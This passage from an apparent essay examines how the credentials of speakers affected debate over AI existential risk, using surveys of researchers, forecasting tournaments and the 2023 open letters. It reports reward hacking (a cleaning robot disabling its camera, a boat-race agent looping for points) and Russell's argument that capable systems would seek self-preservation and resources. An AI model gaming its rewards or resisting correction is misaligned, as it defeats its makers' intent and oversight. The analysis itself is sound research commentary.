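The letter's mildness helps to explain who signed it. Etzioni is listed 15th, and he was soon arguing that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. The machine learning researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious. Two months later all three appeared in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. George told the magazine that AI researchers were a long way from building anything that should concern the public. LeCun stressed how difficult human-level AI would be, and Bengio worried that fear-mongering would drive away students and investors or even provoke attacks on researchers. Their signatures are evidence that they supported safety research, but not that they accepted the AI risk argument.

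### The reply that they did not work in AI

Many critics combined an argument about AI with a remark about who was speaking. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, did both in his November 2014 essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He argued that people were mistaking real advances in one part of AI for progress towards machines with intentions of their own, and that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years. He also observed that the prominent people raising the alarm worked in technology but not in AI. In 2017 he told TechCrunch that Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees did not work in AI either, and that those who did knew how hard it was to turn anything into a working product.

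People who have struggled with robots for decades know something about the obstacles to building a capable machine, so their experience is relevant to the first step of the AI risk argument. It has less bearing on what such a machine would do. Omohundro and Bostrom had described machines that cause harm through the pursuit of harmless goals, such as playing chess or calculating pi, rather than through malevolence. Brooks's essay did not rule this out.

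Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His argument is about timing and doesn't depend on anyone's credentials. Mars would fill up slowly, and settlers would have plenty of time to notice. Ng and his opponents disagreed about whether people would have as much time to notice the dangers of AI. Russell answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

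In Ng's case, the remark about credentials came from a journalist at the website Fusion, who described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies" and imagined Ng putting his face in his hands. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, quotes the article in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his widely read blog Slate Star Codex.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, mostly argued about the consequences of warning about AI. Its president, Robert Atkinson, debated AI risk in 2015 with Russell, two other AI professors and the head of MIRI. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* reports that Atkinson agreed researchers should already be working on safety, but feared that "doomsday scenarios" would dry up research funds or cause a backlash. In January 2016, ITIF gave its annual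 Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, to "alarmists" about AI. Atkinson singled out Musk and Hawking but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite.

Atkinson could be right that alarm harms research even if the danger is real, so his argument does not refute any of the five steps. The award added only a label, which fit poorly because the letter both men had signed called for more research. ITIF also knew from its own event that a leading AI professor shared the concern.

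Others relied more heavily on credentials. When Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar fears, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained of "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence" and said that he, Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates did not truly understand the subject. The complaint was fair to most of the people named, but it did not answer Russell, Hawking's co-author, whom many reporters had left out. Hawking's fame therefore drew attention to the warning but also exposed it to an objection that would have been much weaker against Russell.

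### Scott Alexander's list

When Alexander became interested in AI risk in about 2007, he recalled, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Gates and Musk spoke up, people replied that no real experts believed in it. Alexander wrote his 2015 post to answer this objection. He had noticed that one article after another quoted the same few sceptics, chiefly Ng and LeCun, without reporting whether other AI researchers disagreed.

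He listed ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good. The ten included Russell, Omohundro, David McAllester from the AAAI panel, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Sutton had told the Puerto Rico conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes and that it would "not be under our control".

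The list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. It cannot show how common the worry was, because Alexander looked for researchers who were worried and did not count those who weren't. If 1,000 researchers were eminent enough to qualify, ten would be 1% of them. He also had help from people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, who stood to benefit from a long list.

His criteria were also loose. He included researchers who expected either extreme risk or superhuman AI fairly soon, so the list includes Moravec, who welcomed the idea of robots replacing people. It also includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" before describing his own approach to self-improving machines.

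Alexander did not want his post to be treated as one list competing with another. He argued that the two camps agreed on more than the press suggested, since both opposed bans on AI research and thought a few people should start working on the problem. LeCun, for example, had said that people should design precautions even against a very unlikely and distant uprising. Alexander thought the camps really disagreed about how soon to prepare, and that the answer depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to respond. He saw little sign that most AI researchers had studied that possibility, which limits what even an accurate count of their opinions could show.

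### Skill or fame

The claim that no physical law prevents machines from outperforming brains falls within physicists' field, and it counters the view that superhuman AI is impossible in principle. But most AI researchers who criticised Hawking doubted that anyone knew how to build it or could do so soon, not that it was possible in principle.

Selman raised this objection when he told Popular Science that people new to the area confuse what is possible in principle with what is feasible. The work needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. If it doubles with every added variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A physicist cannot tell from physics alone whether building a better AI is such a problem, and Selman's own expertise did not settle the question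 either. He thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians, but by 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures and were writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

Physicists also disagreed with each other. Freeman Dyson, an eminent theoretical physicist, responded to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think that he did not believe such machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He gave no technical reason for this view and added that he was often wrong. Because Dyson and Hawking were both physicists, readers who trusted the profession could not use it to choose between them.

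The people giving warnings often compared AI with nuclear physics. Russell often told the story of how Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed atomic energy a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Tegmark told Scientific American, in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, that the danger of nuclear weapons would have been hard to explain in 1925, when they were just an idea. Physicists had seen a theoretical danger become real in their own field, which may have made them quicker to take another one seriously. But the comparison did not require a career in physics, since Russell had only a first degree in the subject.

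The Rutherford story shows that an eminent specialist can be badly wrong about what is feasible. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which specialists dismissed an idea and were right. Szilard also had a specific mechanism that physicists could test. He needed an element that released more neutrons than it absorbed, and experiments in 1939 showed that uranium did. In 2014 nobody had a comparable test of whether a capable AI would resist correction.

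Russell drew a more useful lesson from nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as a central part of their work. He wanted AI researchers to treat control the same way. This proposal about how to organise a field makes sense even if nobody can predict when the danger will arrive.

Ballantyne advises people who write outside their field to work with someone who knows it, and the three physicists did this by writing with Russell. Hawking made his prediction to the BBC alone and with little argument, which was closer to epistemic trespassing. Most reporters treated the joint article and the prediction in the same way.

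### Counting the coverage

These examples are headlines that people remembered or archived, so they may be unusual. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, observed that the argument had taken place on blogs and in the popular press, where both sides appeared "in caricature". Researchers who analysed larger samples of press coverage found it less lurid than these headlines.

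For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, had people rate paragraphs that mentioned AI from 30 years of *New York Times* coverage. Coverage had risen sharply since 2009 and had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years. The rise in coverage began well before Hawking's article, so he cannot have started it. The growth in worry about control could reflect his fame, Bostrom's book or improvements in AI. Fast and Horvitz classified the coverage by content, not by speaker, and their data cannot separate these causes.

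*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) counted the sources in 760 articles that British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, which helps explain why reporters quoted companies so often.

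Musk's name appeared in almost 12% of the articles. The count of academic sources groups physicists with machine learning researchers, so it cannot show which of them reporters preferred. It does suggest that by 2018 specialists who wanted to be heard on AI competed mainly with companies and only occasionally with famous physicists.

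## Machine learning researchers in surveys: an argument presented under Stuart Russell's name

Few newspaper readers in 2014 and 2015 learned that Stuart Russell had helped to write the article they knew as Hawking's, but AI researchers already knew who he was. Many had learned their subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which he and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. If researchers discount warnings because they come from outsiders, they should not discount one from Russell. Three large surveys presented his version of the argument, under his name, to people who had published at the main machine learning conferences.

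### The wording of the question

Katja Grace led the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the organisers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The organisers were close to one side of the debate. Three of the five belonged to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and they thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. One of them, Allan Dafoe, wrote the reply to Etzioni with Russell a few months later.

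AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full question, which tells respondents that Stuart Russell summarises an argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and then quotes what he wrote for Edge in 2014. Russell said that the worry was a machine's ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He wrote that the machine's goals might not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system would prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both would help it do its task. These two claims are the second and third steps of the AI risk argument.

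Russell added that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of electricity between its own task, *x*, and a town, *y*, and is told only to make *x* as large as possible. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. Since *x* + *y* = 100, the machine sets *x* to 100 and *y* to 0, and the town goes dark, though the machine's objective doesn't mention the town. This happens often rather than always because it depends on a link between the variables. If the town had its own power station, reducing *y* would not increase *x*. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

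Respondents then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem today and how hard the problem was compared with others in AI. In a separate question, they were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes. The worst of these was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

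### Three waves of answers

The 2016 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the later ones come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so about 1,300 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey answered the ones about Russell's argument.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
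| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| *Does Russell's argument point at an important problem?* | | | |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| *Compared with other problems in AI* | | | |
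| More valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Harder | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| *Chance of an extremely bad outcome* | | | |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Even in 2016, 70% of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, which contradicts the claim that only people outside AI took it seriously. But 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. Ng had made the same distinction between importance and priority in 2015. By 2023, the share who thought it less valuable had fallen to 30%.

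Calling the problem important is much weaker than accepting the AI risk argument. Russell's summary does not mention when capable machines might arrive or whether people could stop them. A researcher could agree with all of it, expect engineers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, and put the chance of catastrophe at zero. In 2022 a quarter of respondents did put it at zero, while almost half gave it at least 10%.

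The share of respondents who rated the problem very important or higher rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then slipped to 54% in 2023. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and several of the field's most eminent researchers publicly warned of extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents moved the year in which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, though authors from the original two answered much like the rest. Researchers evidently took the new systems as evidence of faster progress, but neither the systems nor the warnings seem to have made the typical researcher think the outcome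 more dangerous.

### What Russell's name may have added

Because everyone who received the question saw Russell's name, its presence cannot explain the rise between waves, although his reputation as a critic of AI may have grown, especially after he published *Human Compatible* in 2019. The surveys also cannot show whether the 2016 figure of 70% would have been higher or lower without his name.

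AI Impacts could easily have tested whether Russell's name affected the answers by randomly replacing "Stuart Russell" with "some people" for half the respondents. It ran a similar test in 2023, when it gave half the respondents a slightly different definition of safety research and found no significant difference. With about 660 answers to each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five or six percentage points, so the survey could have detected a fairly modest effect from the name.

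Another question in the same surveys attributed to "some people" the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In each wave, slightly more than half of respondents gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. That figure is not comparable with the answers about Russell's argument, because people can consider a problem important without thinking a particular forecast is likely to be right.

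In 2023, 86% of those asked about Russell's argument rated the problem at least moderately important. Yet when AI Impacts asked how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Many researchers apparently took Russell's concern seriously while attributing other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding.

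That could be a messenger effect, but it could also be a fair judgment of people's fears. In 2016, 74 respondents described the most important misunderstandings about AI. The most common answer, given by 13 of them, was that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Eleven complained that people expected AI to control or fight humans, and seven blamed fiction. Russell's summary includes nothing about dates or robot armies, so a researcher could take his argument seriously and think the public was mistaken without contradiction. But "AI will be in control of us" is close to the conclusion that worried Russell, and some of those 11 may have dismissed an idea from the public that they would have considered more carefully from him.

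### Who answered, and how they read the questions

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, then the 58% of respondents who did would make up only about 9% of everyone contacted (0.15 × 58%). The two groups are unlikely to have differed that much, but the calculation shows why people's reasons for not answering matter.

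AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that people worried about AI were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 to anyone who took part. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance when extinction came up. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, and so are unlikely to have joined out of worry about AI, also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power.

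An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also compared samples of people who did and did not respond. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers would matter if they were much less worried than others, but 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was slightly lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 years or more in their current field.

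Grace also ran something close to a test of messenger effects in 2022, when she sent survey invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. Response rates before reminders were 8–9% for all the different logos. Some affiliations did better than others, but in no pattern that made sense to her. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation too. It also tested only the effect on who replied, not on their answers. Still, the result is reassuring after Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which people who knew the organisers were much more likely to respond.

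Wording affected the answers far more visibly. AI Impacts asked some people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Describing a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Forecasts of timing were even less stable. In 2023 researchers forecast a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* only by 2116.

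A related study of college graduates found a larger effect. Participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that somebody who believes in a one-in-a-million danger would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. The rounding argument is plausible for people who work with probabilities every day. Even so, it would be wiser to treat 5% as evidence that most respondents refused to call the danger negligible than as a measurement.

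The press treated the survey's 5% figure as a measurement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines in January 2024 were all variations on researchers giving AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The figure was a median, which means only that half of the respondents gave 5% or more. AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have had outcomes other than extinction in mind, since the question offered extinction only as an example.

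Critics have also objected that the surveys left out AI ethics conferences. The six venues in the 2023 wave did not include FAccT or AIES, the best-known of these, where many researchers study the harm that existing systems do. The FAQ does not address this objection. Adding researchers from two small conferences to a list of 20,000 people would barely have changed the medians. The omission matters mainly for who counts as an expert, because a survey limited to people who build AI cannot represent everyone who studies its effects. The respondents did share some of the ethicists' priorities. When they rated 11 possible harms, more of them expressed extreme concern about false information, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups and biased systems than about a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals.

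Other surveys of AI researchers found somewhat less worry. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, who gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael and colleagues, 2022) asked specialists in language technology whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% of the 327 participants agreed. The level of concern is therefore somewhat uncertain, but in both surveys at least a substantial minority took the danger seriously.

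AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in 2024 and promised the results soon, but does not appear to have published them by December 2026. In the most recent survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress. Support for slowing AI has probably grown since then, but the questions differ too much to measure the change.

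### The same worry in the field's own terms

While the first survey was under way, in June 2016, a group of machine learning researchers published a different version of the worry. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot:

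- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Oversight.** Its makers cannot check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways to mop, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions.** It learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

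The vase example illustrates Russell's mathematical point. The robot's objective does not include the vase, so the robot breaks it to work slightly faster. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out much of what made Russell's argument frightening, and none of its five problems is a machine that resists being switched off. The paper acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligence but argued that researchers could study accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

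In return, researchers got problems they could test. That December, Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it outscored human players. Omohundro's chess robot had been hypothetical, while this was a small but real instance of the second step, that a machine may act on goals different from those its makers had in mind.

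*Concrete Problems* became a standard reference for safety research. Because of where they worked, its authors were insiders in a way that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not. They had also changed the claim and offered experiments, and any of these three differences could explain why colleagues found the paper easier to accept.

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had 28 machine learning researchers read and rate pieces about AI safety by different authors. The researchers tended to prefer pieces written for a machine learning audience. These were mostly by machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical than the others. One of the favourites was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*.

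This result fits a preference for machine learning authors or for machine learning content equally well, because the same pieces had both. To separate them, Gates and Burns would have needed to put Steinhardt's name on a philosopher's essay for half the readers, as Hovland and Weiss had done with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Twenty-eight people are also too few to detect anything but a large difference. Content probably explains more of the result than authorship. These readers could judge a technical argument for themselves, and people who train neural networks have good reason to want to know how a danger would arise in one. The distinction may hardly matter to anybody trying to persuade such readers, but it matters for deciding whether their earlier indifference was a reaction to philosophers or to arguments that contained nothing they could check.

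### Whether researchers knew the argument

Researchers can hardly weigh an argument they have not encountered. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the third step of the AI risk argument, although it had been central to Bostrom's bestseller. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

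Field found that the experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people might fail to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic concepts. He concluded that these concepts should be explained better, assuming that the experts were less worried because they knew less.

Causation could equally run the other way. An expert who already thinks the danger absurd has no reason to read about it, while a worried one will soon come across the vocabulary. Friends and employers could also produce both the worry and the knowledge, since a researcher who joins a laboratory with a large safety team will pick up its terms and concerns together. The AI Impacts data have the same ambiguity. People who had thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or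 a similarly severe loss of power, compared with 5% for those who had thought little, but Grace and colleagues point out that concern may have led people to think about the subject.

Researchers who have not heard the term "instrumental convergence" may still accept the idea. Russell's summary states it in one plain sentence without naming it. Most conference authors who read the summary called the problem important, and if Field's experts are typical, many of them would not have recognised the term. This gives some support to Field's view that explanation helps, but it does not show that explanation would raise anyone's estimate of the danger, because AI Impacts never compared people who had read the summary with people who had not.

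### Months of argument between specialists and forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, tested more directly whether people change their minds after hearing the arguments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament, which brought specialists on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general together with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. From June to October, the participants made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

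Their median estimates of the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 remained far apart:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| Specialists in AI | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, because they cover only literal extinction by a set date. The groups were also small and the intervals wide. But the AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters', after months in which each side could hear the other's case.

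If people judged the argument without regard to who made it, those who had shared all their arguments should have ended up closer to agreement. Perhaps the AI specialists and superforecasters did not share everything, since both relied partly on experience that is hard to put into words. The specialists had a feel for how quickly systems were improving, and the superforecasters had learned from many alarming predictions that failed. The two groups may also have started with different assumptions about how often new technologies cause unprecedented disasters, which no argument about AI in particular would settle.

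The specialists' higher estimates may reflect selection rather than knowledge, since people who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody had tested whether their skill extended to events 78 years away.

The tournament also weakens the simplest reading of Field's result, that researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. The superforecasters spent months with people who knew the arguments well and still considered extinction very unlikely. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers are unconcerned, but it can't fully explain every sceptic's view.

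### Whose forecasts held up

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence for a listener who must choose between experts. The surveys contain dated predictions, some of which can be checked. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school history essay by about 2026 and simple, readable Python code by about 2024. ChatGPT could do both in November 2022. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

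The researchers' largest errors were about mathematics. In 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in about 43 years. In 2023 respondents gave even odds of AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. On 8 September 2026, more than two decades before that date, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Some 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

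In 2016, researchers' citation counts and seniority made no significant difference to when they thought machines would outperform people at everything, but the country where they had taken their first degree did. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. A journalist who chose the most cited researcher available would therefore have learned no more about the field's expectations than one who chose a junior author.

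Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July. Todd was more bullish than most but also underestimated progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

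This is evidence in favour of specialists and against dismissing company leaders' predictions as salesmanship. The leaders had the strongest motive to exaggerate, but their predictions came closest, possibly because they saw unreleased systems before anyone else. However, the record covers only eighteen months, and the boldest forecasters will look wise in a period of unusually fast progress.

The record also covers only the first step of the AI risk argument, the arrival of sufficiently capable AI. A person's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly the chance that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives. If the superforecasters' 0.38% was too low only because they expected AI too late, becoming certain of its arrival would raise their estimate to the AI specialists' 3% only if they had originally given arrival a chance of about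 13% (0.38 ÷ 3). If they had started at 50%, their estimate would rise only to 0.76%. Faster progress might also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the chance that it causes extinction. But most of the gap between the two groups probably concerns what capable machines would do, which forecasts of revenue or mathematics scores can't test.

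## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the open letters of 2023

The typical machine learning researcher rated the chance of catastrophe about the same in late 2023 as a year earlier, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent, had changed their minds. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the method behind ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and critics could not object that they worked outside the field. LeCun, who had much the same expertise, thought they were wrong.

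### Two texts in two months

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that demanded much more than the one it had organised in 2015. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

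Bengio signed the letter. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him as saying a week later that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. Hinton did not sign, though he was already worried. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that in March he had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May both men's names headed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

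| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Released | 28 March | 30 May |
| Length | about 600 words | 22 words |
| Dangers named | propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might replace people, loss of control | extinction |
| Request | a six-month pause, along with new regulators, audits and liability rules | treat the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
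| Early signatures | more than 2,000 in three days | more than 350 |
| Leading laboratories | few signatures | heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such fears only in private.

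This makes a signature on the statement easier to interpret than one on either of the institute's letters. Those who signed in 2015 had endorsed research, and those who signed in March 2023 might have been worried about propaganda. Everyone who signed in May had said that extinction was a risk worth the world's attention. They did not have to say how likely it was, how it would happen or what to do about it, so a researcher who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both sign.

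Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, is on the center's list of signatories. He had always favoured research on the problem, so his signature does not strictly contradict the panel's report, but he had once thought the public needed reassurance.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

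Some signatories hardly agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he knew the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". He was counting on a messenger effect and signed to increase it.

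The signatories wanted attention, and some hoped to alert regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious while their competitors rushed ahead. The dangers the signatories described were mostly near-term: false information, cloned voices that criminals could use in ransom calls, users who grow attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the companies' approach "bad engineering" and asked what would happen if railways worked that way.

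A few came closer to the AI risk argument. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton's co-author, made its second step by referring to Norbert Wiener's old warning that people who give a system an objective to optimise do not know in advance what the best solution will look like. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

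The sample is small, and three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. But the contributors approved the way the paper presents them, so the individual accounts are reliable, and they are enough to show that signing the letter did not always mean believing that AI could cause extinction. Vardi, a senior computer scientist, would apparently have signed whether or not it could, so his signature is good evidence that he wanted AI companies to face more scrutiny but not evidence about the third or fourth step.

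The number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at over 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page shows 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that early signatures in the names of LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, were fake, and that the institute then began verifying new ones.

### New evidence and an old argument

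Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes a talk Hinton gave at a conference two days after the news of his departure from Google. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than brains. GPT-4 changed his mind because it had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person and was beginning to reason with common sense. He added that many copies of a digital model can run on different machines, and "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it", whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics.

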